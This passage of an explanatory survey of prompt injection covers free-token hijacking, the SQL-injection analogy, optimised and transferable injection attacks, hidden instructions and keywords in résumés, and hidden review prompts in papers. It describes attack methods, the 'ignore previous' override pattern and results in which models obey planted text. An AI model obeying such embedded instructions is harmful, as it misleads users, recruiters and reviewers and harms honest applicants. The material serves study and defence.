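90 × $0.002 = $0.18 a minute, and $0.18 × 1,440 minutes = $259.20 a day.

This is a projection, since nobody measured a loss. The figure of 90,000 comes from OpenAI's page on rate limits, so the estimate holds only if the attacker uses the full allowance day and night without the developer noticing. Even a fraction of the projected loss could matter to a small company offering a free product.

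A case from 2026 shows that people want this kind of free computing. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers noticed in March that the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle would answer programming questions. One developer worked out how to reach the bot from other software, and another connected it to a popular coding tool. Chipotle soon changed the product to stop this.

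This may not have been prompt injection. The bot apparently answered questions about code when asked, so users may not have had to override any instruction. Lawyers told Gizmodo they doubted that off-topic use of a free public chatbot was criminal hacking, and one compared it to taking too many free samples in a shop. Another thought it didn't meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs, but saw more legal risk in the second developer's published guide to doing the same with other companies' bots.

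Much larger losses come from stolen credentials. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that Google's threat analysts and the security firm Mandiant warned about criminals who take over companies' access to language models. In some cases, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, more than 380 times the estimate for Parea. These criminals don't need to trick a model, because they can use the victim's account directly.

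### How far the analogy with SQL injection holds

HouYi's design comes from older attacks on websites, chiefly SQL injection. In SQL injection, the attacker's text often starts with a character, such as a quotation mark, that closes the part of the command the programmer left open. HouYi's separator is supposed to do the same to a prompt.

The analogy with SQL injection shows that both attacks arise from joining trusted and untrusted text, but it is less helpful for predicting which attacks will work. A closing quotation mark has a fixed meaning in SQL, but no character has a fixed effect on how a language model interprets a prompt. In the pilot, the escape-characters attack succeeded in exactly the same cases as the naive attack, so the special characters added nothing. Yi Liu and colleagues later tested HouYi with different separators, and the version limited to special characters like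 these was the least effective, behind those that relied on the meaning of the text.

An early defence borrowed from SQL also failed. In September 2022, Willison recorded that Riley Goodside had proposed putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, much as programmers neutralise special characters in a database command. GPT-3 then translated Goodside's hostile sentence instead of obeying it, but another user, Brian Mastenbrook, soon found an input that seemed to get past the defence.

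The most direct criticism of the analogy with SQL injection comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists. Databases already distinguish instructions from data, and a parameterized query enforces that distinction. The technology underlying language models lacks it, and training a model to prioritize instructions or marking which part of the prompt is data is an attempt to add it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

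He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers on behalf of someone who has fewer. Developers can normally fix such a program, but he doubts that they can fix a language model. He therefore advises them to limit the damage a confused model can do, and to avoid using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

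This was a firmer version of a view David C had put forward in August 2023 in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, where he wrote that prompt injection might be inherent in the technology. He also suggested that testers might need methods closer to social engineering, or manipulating people, than to classical attacks on software. HouYi fits that description quite well, since it surrounds the attacker's request with an ordinary-looking one and a plausible change of subject.

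The difference matters for defences that work most of the time. Willison (2025) objects to the common argument that no security fix is perfect, so one that stops 99% of prompt injections is good enough. Parameterized queries, correctly applied, stop all SQL injection, and a programmer who forgets one can fix the mistake and restore full protection. A database defence that failed 1% of the time would leave every system that relied on it unsafe, because attackers can keep trying.

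The analogy with SQL injection is almost exact in one respect, though. Willison, in *18 posts tagged “sql-injection”*, passes on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about the special markers that separate the parts of a chat. If a user types the characters of a marker, some software converts them into the real marker. This lets the user forge a boundary in the conversation, just as an attacker closes a quotation in SQL. The proper fix is to encode those characters as ordinary text whenever they come from an untrusted source. This prevents forged markers but does not stop instructions written in plain words.

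Prompt injection can also lead to real SQL injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe earlier research on chatbots that turn a user's question into a database command and run it. In the case they discuss, the chatbot's database account could access every table and run any command, so an outsider with no direct access to the database could ask for its contents in ordinary English. A parameterized query would be little help because the model writes the whole command instead of filling a gap in one that a programmer wrote. Giving the account fewer permissions would help, even if the model remained just as easy to trick.

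Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that in such cases the model usually passes the attacker's influence to software that trusts its output, rather than creating the underlying weakness. They tested their own application with a related attack that makes a server send web requests for the attacker, and the results varied substantially across seven models. Changing the model may therefore change the odds of an attack, but it doesn't fix the unsafe design.

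The NCSC compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Safer defaults became normal only after years of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their products, this time without an equivalent of the parameterized query to end it.

### A retest on models trained for one task

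Yi Liu and colleagues thought that three of the applications had resisted attack because their models were specialised. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025) provides some evidence on that explanation, although its aim was to test a defence called JATMO. JATMO takes a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and trains it to do a single job. The hope is that a model never trained to follow instructions will treat an attacker's instructions as more data.

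Suri and McCrae trained three small open models to summarise groups of three customer reviews of beauty products. For comparison, they gave the same training to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already followed instructions. They then attacked all four models with a modified version of HouYi. They used 72 prompts to try to make each model add a particular word to its summary, and another 72 to try to make it give the current date.

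| Model | Summary quality (ROUGE-L) | Added the word | Gave the date | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.29 | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.33 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.43 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three specialised base models were much harder to attack than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which supports the explanation that Yi Liu and colleagues gave, but none was immune. Suri and McCrae suggest that base models pick up some tendency to obey commands from the tutorials and how-to pages in their original training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same narrow training, and every attack on it still succeeded, so teaching an instruction-following model one job evidently didn't stop it from following other instructions.

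Models that wrote better summaries were also easier to hijack. Suri and McCrae see a trade-off between quality and security, but four models are too few to establish one. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference summaries used for ROUGE-L, a measure related to the benchmark's ROUGE-1, so GPT-3.5 Turbo has an advantage on that measure. The smallest Qwen model and Llama 2 differ by about two successful attacks out of 144.

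The scoring may also have counted some failed attacks as successes. In the date test, a reply could count as a success if it contained a phrase such as "current date", so a model that merely repeated part of the attacker's text might have counted as hijacked.

Suri and McCrae tested bare models, without the format rules and time limits that protected some commercial products in 2023, so their results don't show how many of the original 31 applications are still vulnerable.

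## Automated attacks in the study by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues

Someone who plants an instruction in a PDF doesn't know what readers will ask an assistant to do with the file. One reader may want a summary, and another a keyword search. The application may also add earlier conversation to the prompt. Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues therefore looked for universal injected text, a single text that works across many user requests and documents.

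As before, let *s* be the user's instruction, *x* the document's own text and *f* the model. If *u* is the injected text and *r* is the reply the attacker wants, the attack succeeds when

*f*(*s* ⊕ *x* ⊕ *u*) = *r*.

The attacker has to fix *u* before the user chooses *s*, so *u* must produce the desired reply for a wide range of instructions.

Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues argue that hand-written attacks become much less effective when the instruction or the data changes. In the benchmark by Yupei Liu and colleagues, however, the combined attack did about equally well whatever the target task was. The injected tasks in that benchmark always competed with the user's task, whereas Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues also considered attackers who want the user to get an answer with something added to it.

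### Three objectives

The study sorts attackers' objectives into three types. Suppose an attacker wants to advertise a café through a town's annual report, and a resident asks an assistant to summarise the report.

- With a static objective, the model gives the same reply whatever the user asks and whatever the document contains. The resident sees only the sentence "Visit the Blue Door Café."
- With a semi-dynamic objective, the model gives the attacker's fixed content first and then answers the user. The resident sees the sentence about the café, followed by an ordinary summary.
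- With a dynamic objective, the model blends the attacker's content into a relevant answer. The summary might say that more people are visiting the town centre and name the café as the main reason.

The static objective covers goal hijacking and the injected tasks in Yupei Liu's benchmark. Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues class prompt leaking as a semi-dynamic objective, because the reply combines a fixed opening with text that depends on the user's instruction.

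Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues consider the dynamic objective the most dangerous because it is the hardest to detect. A static reply fails to answer the question, and a semi-dynamic reply has an odd opening that may make the user suspicious. In a dynamic reply, the attacker's claim looks like part of the answer. A user who asked for a summary of a report would have to check the summary against the report to catch the claim, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The argument is reasonable, but the study didn't test it on people.

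### Results on Llama 2

The method searches automatically for effective text using the model's gradients, which measure how changes to the input would affect the probability of a given reply. Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues used it to attack the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, searching with only five training samples. They then tested the resulting text on 1,400 examples, 200 from each of seven language tasks.

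Liu and colleagues compared their automated attack with three hand-written ones: the naive attack, the combined attack and an attack based on repeated characters, which had done well in an online prompt injection game. For the semi-dynamic and dynamic objectives, an attack succeeded if the reply contained a chosen keyword, such as the attacker's web address. GPT-4 then judged whether the successful replies were also relevant to the user's request. The static objective required an exact match with the attacker's phrase.

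| Objective | Success by keyword or exact match | Success after GPT-4's check | Each hand-written attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.81 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Semi-dynamic | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Dynamic | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0 |

The study reports an average success rate of 50% (the mean of 81%, 35% and 34%), but results varied widely. When the user's task was spam detection, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with the static objective but only 10% with the dynamic one.

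The training samples did not include summarisation, the request in the PDF example. The static attack worked on it 36% of the time, its lowest rate on any task, but the semi-dynamic attack worked 68% of the time, its highest rate. The injected text could therefore work on a request not used in the search, though not reliably.

An older gradient-based search that other researchers had developed for jailbreaking scored 0.79, 0.21 and 0.34 on the same measure. Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues improved on it mainly for the semi-dynamic objective. Most of the advantage over hand-written attacks came from automated search itself.

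### Why the combined attack scored zero

The combined attack's zeros here are unexpected, because it was the strongest attack in Yupei Liu and colleagues' benchmark. A difference in models can't explain them, since both studies tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In the earlier benchmark, the combined attack's ASV on that model averaged about 0.52 over the 49 pairs of tasks, close to the 0.54 the model scored when asked directly to do the injected tasks. When the injected task was sentiment analysis, the ASV was at least 0.83 for every target task.

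Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the harmless tasks in earlier tests. Their own 15 goals came from sample replies that ChatGPT had written and rated as fairly to extremely dangerous. The goals included sending the user to a fraudulent website, asking for private information and recommending destructive computer commands. Llama 2's chat version had safety training, which could have led it to reject such goals. That would fit the lower, but not zero, success rate that Cui and colleagues found for prohibited tasks on Llama 3.

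Stricter scoring may account for some of the rest. Under the static objective, a reply that added a polite opening to the attacker's phrase would count as a failure. But the combined attack also scored zero on the other two objectives, where the keyword test was fairly lenient.

The wording of the combined attack also differed between the two studies. In their examples for the semi-dynamic and dynamic objectives, Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues leave out the usual instruction to ignore what came before, presumably because the attacker still wants the model to handle the user's request. The two zeros for these objectives therefore come from a weaker version of the attack.

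The study doesn't report a test of the combined attack with harmless goals, so how much each difference contributed is unknown. If safety training did block the hand-written attacks, the optimised text probably worked partly as a jailbreak, overcoming refusal as well as redirecting the model.

The zeros don't hold for hand-written attacks in general. *LongPIBench* (Yupei Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in long documents, with goals such as getting a paper a high score or a job applicant shortlisted. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the combined attack succeeded every time in peer review and résumé screening, 33% of the time in code review and 25% in email summaries. The attacker's goal in the email task was to get a chosen link into the summary, which is close to the goals in Xiaogeng Liu's study. The combined attack did worst on that task on seven of the eight models, so the attacker's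 goal seems to matter, although the documents and user requests also differed between tasks.

### Limits of the method

The main test used only Llama 2 7B, which was small even in 2024. The attacker also needs the model's parameters to calculate gradients. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their main models private.

Gradients may not be essential to this kind of search. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared a gradient-based search with one that proposed changes at random. On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient-based version about 25%. The random version still used the model's internal probabilities to choose among its proposals, so it wouldn't help an attacker who sees only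 the replies.

Optimised text also tends to look like nonsense, so it can be flagged by a perplexity check, which measures how improbable text is according to a language model. Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that the check takes a lot of compute, because it requires at least one extra run of a model.

Hand-written attacks are harder to catch with a perplexity check because an instruction in ordinary English doesn't look improbable. In Yupei Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the check missed between 77% and 100% of combined attacks, depending on the target task. A check that catches optimised text may therefore do little against a plain sentence in a résumé. Researchers who build detectors now test them on both kinds of attack. *PIShield* (2025), for example, includes Xiaogeng Liu's attack under the name "Universal" alongside the five hand-written classes.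 The search that produces this attack can also be run against a defended model to test the defence.

A well-chosen message can also work as well as optimised text, or better. In *LongPIBench*, a single reusable optimised text succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B in all the peer review and résumé cases, 87% of the code reviews and 71% of the email summaries. A hand-written message that pretended to come from someone in authority, such as a conference's organisers, had the same results except on email summaries, where it succeeded in 70% of cases. *TopicAttack* (2025) reports that its readable text, which leads gradually from the document's subject to the attacker's instruction, beat two gradient-based attacks on two small open models.

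### Transfer to newer models

An attacker who can't see inside a commercial model could optimise text on an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial one. Researchers call this transfer. *OET* (Pan, Liu and Xiao, 2025), a follow-up that Xiaogeng Liu co-wrote, tested optimised text on eight sets of questions. Success rates ranged from 15% to 99% on three small open models, but from 1% to 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 10% on GPT-4o-mini. The attacker's goal was only to make the model print a harmless phrase, so safety refusals are unlikely to explain the low rates.

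More recently, Hofer and colleagues tested attacks on simulated agents that handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team messages. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. They optimised injected text on Qwen3-4B, kept the cases in which it had worked at least once, and tried the same text on seven other models.

| Model | Text optimised for one task | Text optimised for many tasks |
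|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The text kept much of its effect on other Qwen models, even far larger ones, but lost nearly all of it on models from other companies. This suggests that differences in design and training matter more than size. However, Hofer and colleagues optimised the text on only one small model, and they note that using several at once might improve transfer.

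How well an injection transfers also depends on which model it was first effective against. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) studied readable injections based on persuasion. Of the tasks in which an injection hijacked GPT-5, an average of 82.5% could also be hijacked on other models, compared with 39.1% for DeepSeek-R1, which was easier to attack. An attacker would therefore do better to develop an injection on the most robust model available, but gradient-based methods can't do this when the most robust models are closed.

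Other automated methods don't need gradients. Hofer and colleagues also had GPT-5 write injections, observe the target's responses and revise its text. This succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for the gradient-based search. On GPT-5 the rate was 4.7%, but at least one of the repeated attempts worked in 30% of the task pairs. Commands to override the user's request mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked looked like ordinary document content, such as payment details in a bill, or presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. A perplexity check would probably miss such text.

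Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward, has also produced attacks that transfer to other models. *Learning to Inject* (2026) developed injected text on GPT-5-nano and tried it on five other models. One odd-looking pattern that recurred in the text worked on up to 70 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the partial exception in Hofer and colleagues' test. This suggests that text doesn't have to be readable to transfer, but success on one model is not evidence that such text works on every model.

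*Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks, and found that this model could also attack leading models it had not trained against, including GPT-6-Luna. The model's ability to write injections transferred to these new targets, rather than a single fixed string like Xiaogeng Liu's. The result shows that automated attacks remain a threat to 2026 models, but it doesn't show that text optimised on Llama 2 would work on them.

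An attacker who hides instructions in a document may not need any of these methods. In *LongPIBench*, the hand-written message from a false authority succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, averaged over the four document tasks. Without an attack, the model produced the attacker's desired result 8% of the time.

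## Hidden text in job applicants' résumés

The applicant who adds "Print yes" to a résumé was hypothetical, and the benchmark by Yupei Liu and colleagues contains no hiring task. Two of those colleagues, Yuqi Jia and Neil Gong, later joined a team that searched real applications for the same trick. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reported in May 2026 that about 1% of résumés contained hidden text apparently meant to influence screening software, though very little of that text consisted of instructions.

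### How the team searched 200,000 résumés

The 196,682 résumés came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that collaborated on the study and now uses the team's detectors in its products. Of these, 83,277 came from hireEZ's candidate-matching product and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several applicant tracking systems, the databases employers use to manage applications, and date from July 2019 to December 2025.

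The main detector first uses a program to check how each piece of text looks on the page and flag anything a reader could hardly see, such as text that is tiny or almost the same colour as the background. GPT-5 then judges whether each flagged passage is a deliberate attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. A second detector gives a model pictures of the pages along with the extracted text, and asks it what appears only in the extracted text.

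Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés, and the team checked a sample by hand.

| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the main detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the second detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, the team estimated that 86% of the main detector's flags were correct, compared with 93% of the second detector's. They used the main detector for the full count because running it on the whole collection cost about $20, while the second would have cost an estimated $2,680.

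The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of the matching set and 0.91% of the tracking-system set. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector misses some cases. But if 14% of the flags were wrong, as in the checked sample, removing them would lower the overall figure to about 0.9%. The true figure could also be well above 1%. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no missed cases, but that result is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 3% among unflagged résumés.

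Another hiring platform, Greenhouse, similarly estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup reported hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. The report doesn't include either company's counting method, so the gap may come from different definitions as much as different applicants.

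### The jump in 2024

In Zhang and colleagues' data, the rate of hidden injections jumped and then declined, although they write in their abstract that such injections have "increased noticeably over the past one to two years". In the tracking-system set, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The matching set starts only in mid-2024, and its rate fell from around 1.5% to around 1.0%.

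The team estimated that the number of such résumés still grew, because hireEZ's matching product was handling more applications. An employer may therefore see more hidden text each year even as the share of applicants using it falls.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the jump and that fear of detection caused the decline, but their data can't test either idea. The early figures show that the practice predates screening by language models. Applicants who hid text in 2019 were probably trying to influence keyword searches and older matching software.

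### What the hidden text contained

A language model sorted the flagged passages by content. Of the flagged résumés, 90.5% in the matching set and 95.7% in the tracking-system set contained no explicit instruction. Most of these hid a list of skills. Others hid work experience, qualifications, or requirements copied from a job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection".

By these percentages, about 140 résumés contained a hidden instruction, or roughly one in 1,400 in the collection. About 60% of them used the combined attack from Yupei Liu's benchmark and about 28% used the naive attack. The team found no optimised text of the kind Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues produced. This fits with the idea that ordinary applicants use plain language, although a detector that discards stray text might also discard optimised text that looks like nonsense.

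Hidden instructions were more common in the newer matching set, which the team says may mean the practice is growing. But the two sets come from different sources, so the difference may not reflect a change over time.

Applicants may have good reason to hide skills in a résumé rather than commands. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as education and experience, then match the contents against the job requirements. Sorting may drop a hidden command, but it can place a hidden skill in the skills field with the genuine ones.

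### Whether hidden keywords count as prompt injection

Most of these résumés contain no prompt injection by Yupei Liu's definition. Liu and colleagues note that "prompt" means an instruction, or an instruction combined with data, "not bare data". A hidden list of programming languages doesn't qualify because it is data without an instruction.

Two later papers also tie the term to instructions. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of attack techniques, defines injected text as text designed so that the model treats it as "a high-authority instruction". *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) counts a case as injection only if the model treats some of the applicant's text as a directive. It also excludes false claims visible on the page, calling them "a truthfulness problem rather than an injection problem".

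The best argument for this narrow reading is that hidden keywords don't change the model's task. The model still assesses the applicant, as the hiring manager asked, but on false or padded evidence. The same false claim in visible text could mislead it in the same way, and few people would call that an attack on the model. The distinction also affects the choice of defence, because training a model to disregard commands in a résumé won't stop it from counting the skills listed there, which it must do to assess the applicant.

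Zhang and colleagues, including the two who helped write the narrower definition, count both hidden instructions and hidden keywords. This makes sense for an employer, because in both cases the applicant hopes to get a better result by giving the software something a human reader can't see, and comparing the page with its text layer can expose either. Yupei Liu's paper isn't entirely consistent on this, since its abstract describes the attack as injecting "malicious instruction/data". OWASP's broader definition probably includes hidden keywords too.

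Hidden data can also work better than a hidden instruction. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, added different kinds of hidden text to profiles from LinkedIn and tested 150 candidate-job pairs. They counted an attack as successful if the model raised its rating of the candidate by at least one level on a three-level scale. Invented work experience succeeded more often than a direct instruction in 10 of the 12 model set-ups. On GPT-4o mini, it succeeded 40% of the time and the instruction 13%. But the invented experience came with a line claiming that the candidate met every requirement, so this wasn't a test of false facts alone.

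Hidden keywords, the most common trick in the hireEZ résumés, were the weakest method in 10 of the 12 set-ups. They raised the rating between 7% and 23% of the time, except on two GPT-5 models running with minimal reasoning, where nearly every method worked. In these tests, a language model read the whole résumé. Hidden keywords may work better on software that matches keywords, which Mu and colleagues didn't test.

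The most successful method in most set-ups was a hidden notice that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. The notice was worded partly as information and partly as an order, and a model might respond to either.

The narrow definition is more useful for explaining what goes wrong inside an application, and it fits the other cases of prompt injection covered so far. Under that definition, the rate is about 0.07%, because the 1% figure includes all hidden text meant to influence screening, not just hidden instructions. Barach cites the 1% figure as evidence that hidden instructions are a real problem, which makes them sound far more common than the study found.

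### Experiments on ranking

Self-praise is another borderline case. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, Baxi, Xu and colleagues compared it with an instruction. They asked a model to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. The self-praise was one sentence calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified, while the instruction was to treat the candidate as better than all the others, whatever the résumé contained. Neither added any skills or experience to the résumé.

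Baxi and colleagues used years of experience as a proxy for candidate quality. All ten candidates in the equal pool had five years, the minimum for the job, while the mixed pool had five candidates with five years and five with ten. When only one résumé contained the added text, the team ran each test 100 times, shuffling the résumés each time. They measured how often that candidate rose, and by how many places, compared with the same ranking without the text.

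| Candidate with the added text | Model | Self-praise: places gained (how often) | Instruction: places gained (how often) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
| Equal pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Mixed pool, ten years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| Mixed pool, ten years | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Mixed pool, five years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
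| Mixed pool, five years | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

The average place in a list of ten is 5.5, so a candidate can gain at most 4.5 places on average in the equal pool. DeepSeek's average gain of more than four places means that it usually ranked the candidate at or near the top. Its results were almost the same whether the hidden sentence praised the candidate or gave an order. With GPT-4o-mini, praise usually had no effect, but the order often worked. The model's average gain of 0.6 places for self-praise is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 7%, because nearly every success would have to be a jump from last place to first.

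Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. That holds for self-praise on both models and for the instruction on GPT-4o-mini, but not for the instruction on DeepSeek, where the average gain across the two experience groups was 4.2 places, about the same as in the equal pool.

Most of that gain came from the less experienced candidates. Their average place beforehand was eighth at worst, which would mean DeepSeek had ranked all five at the bottom. A rise of 6.5 places therefore takes such a candidate to an average of 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. The more experienced candidates gained less, partly because they started near the top.

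The study covers one job, one pool size and two models, and years of experience are a crude measure of quality. The models received the added text directly, so the experiments don't show how often a hidden line survives when a real file is converted to text.

### When many applicants use the same trick

Baxi and colleagues then added the text to more of the ten résumés, running 30 rounds per test. In the equal pool, the gains with DeepSeek shrank steadily, and the success rate approached zero once about 80% of candidates had the text. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern with the instruction, while self-praise helped candidates little, however many used it. In the mixed pool, where the team gave the text to one experience group at a time, the gains also fell as more of the group used it.

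Much of this collapse occurs because one candidate can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so the gains and losses always add up to zero. If the text raises a model's assessment of all ten candidates equally, their ranks don't change, even though the model may be just as easy to influence as before.

The result therefore doesn't apply to a screening tool that judges each résumé separately. If the tool checks only whether an applicant has three years of PyTorch experience, every applicant who uses the trick could pass, because one false "yes" doesn't make another less likely.

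When the trick moves one candidate up a ranking, it moves others down, often including candidates who didn't use it. The study didn't measure this harm. At the rate found in the hireEZ data, a job with 100 applicants would attract about one résumé with hidden text, and the experiments found the largest effects when only one candidate used the trick. However, most real cases involve hidden keywords, which Baxi and colleagues didn't test.

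### Evidence that hidden text changes hiring decisions

The hireEZ résumés don't include hiring outcomes, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't see who had been shortlisted. They also chose not to test attacks on working hiring systems because that might have harmed applicants. Their 2,030 flagged résumés are therefore evidence only of attempts. To get someone hired, the hidden text would have to survive conversion and improve the model's assessment enough to matter, and the applicant would still have to satisfy the people who make the offer.

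Laboratory tests show that the model's assessment is vulnerable to hidden text. Mu and colleagues asked three people with hiring experience to judge 61 candidate-job pairings, and all three rejected the same 19. The models rated those 19 as possible or strong matches 5% of the time without an attack and 42% of the time with hidden text, averaged over all the methods.

In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four newer open models in November 2026 and found that three, when unprotected, often obeyed instructions placed in résumés. Separating the résumé text from the employer's instructions reduced the rate at which models obeyed from about 96% to below 6% in their summary figures, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still obeyed under one form of separation.

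A recruiter who reads the model's reasons may not notice the manipulation. Roy and colleagues looked at 93 cases in which an instruction from a résumé or a user of the software had reversed the model's decision. In all 93, the model's justification also had a new flaw, such as an unsupported claim that the candidate met a requirement.

Evidence from actual job searches is anecdotal. One graduate told the New York Times that about 60 applications with an ordinary résumé led to one interview, while about 30 with hidden prompts led to six interviews and a job. The two batches went out at different times, and nobody knows which employers used a language model or whether it read the hidden text. HR professionals quoted by Fortune (2024) doubted that hiding white text in a résumé was very effective.

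Recruiters may also reject applicants who hide text in their résumés. A recruiter at the software company Commercetools told the newspaper that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates responsible. The Star also reports that a British recruiter found a hidden instruction when he changed a résumé's text to black. He phoned the applicant, who said the idea came from TikTok and saw nothing wrong with it. The applicant didn't get the job.

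## Hidden instructions in scientific papers under review

Like job applicants, researchers who submit a paper for peer review control a document that other people evaluate, and some of those people give it to a language model to read. Peer reviewers are experts who advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a paper. Many venues forbid them to use AI, but their workload has grown quickly. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026).

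### The manuscripts found in July 2025

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 manuscripts on arXiv contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for a good review. arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were about computer science.

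Six days later, Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, searched for similar wording and found it in 18 papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) sorts the instructions into four types. Ten papers asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

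Nature's reporters counted 18 papers with hidden messages, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Gibney (2025) wrote in Nature's own news report, *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review*, that some of the studies would be removed from preprint servers.

Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied them from one another. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* traces the idea to a social media post by a researcher at the chip company Nvidia.

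Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers. This may be because hidden instructions are easier to find on arXiv, rather than because its users write them more often. The Blog of the APA's *LLM usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025) explains that conferences receive only the finished PDF, while arXiv encourages authors to upload their source files and lets anyone download them. An author could also hide an instruction in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly. Lin therefore treats 18 as a lower bound, and the count can't be turned into a rate like the one for the hireEZ résumés.

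Hidden instructions have since turned up outside arXiv. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) described one that Nick Brown, a researcher who investigates suspect papers, found inside a figure in a preprint on SSRN, one of the sites where Lin had found none. The journal version of that paper didn't contain it. Retraction Watch also reported a hidden prompt in an article published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis, which publishes the journal, retracted the article after its authors confirmed inserting the text.

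### Trap, questionable practice or misconduct

The authors Nikkei Asia interviewed disagreed about whether hiding prompts was acceptable. An associate professor at KAIST called the hidden prompt inappropriate and said the paper, due to appear at ICML, would be withdrawn. KAIST said it had not known about the practice, did not tolerate it and would draw up guidelines on the use of AI. A Waseda professor defended the hidden prompt as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI", saying that many conferences ban AI reviews.

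Some authors have a real grievance about peer review. One who spoke to the Blog of the APA had a reviewer who recommended rejection and did not respond to follow-up messages, although the other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance. The editors did not replace that reviewer.

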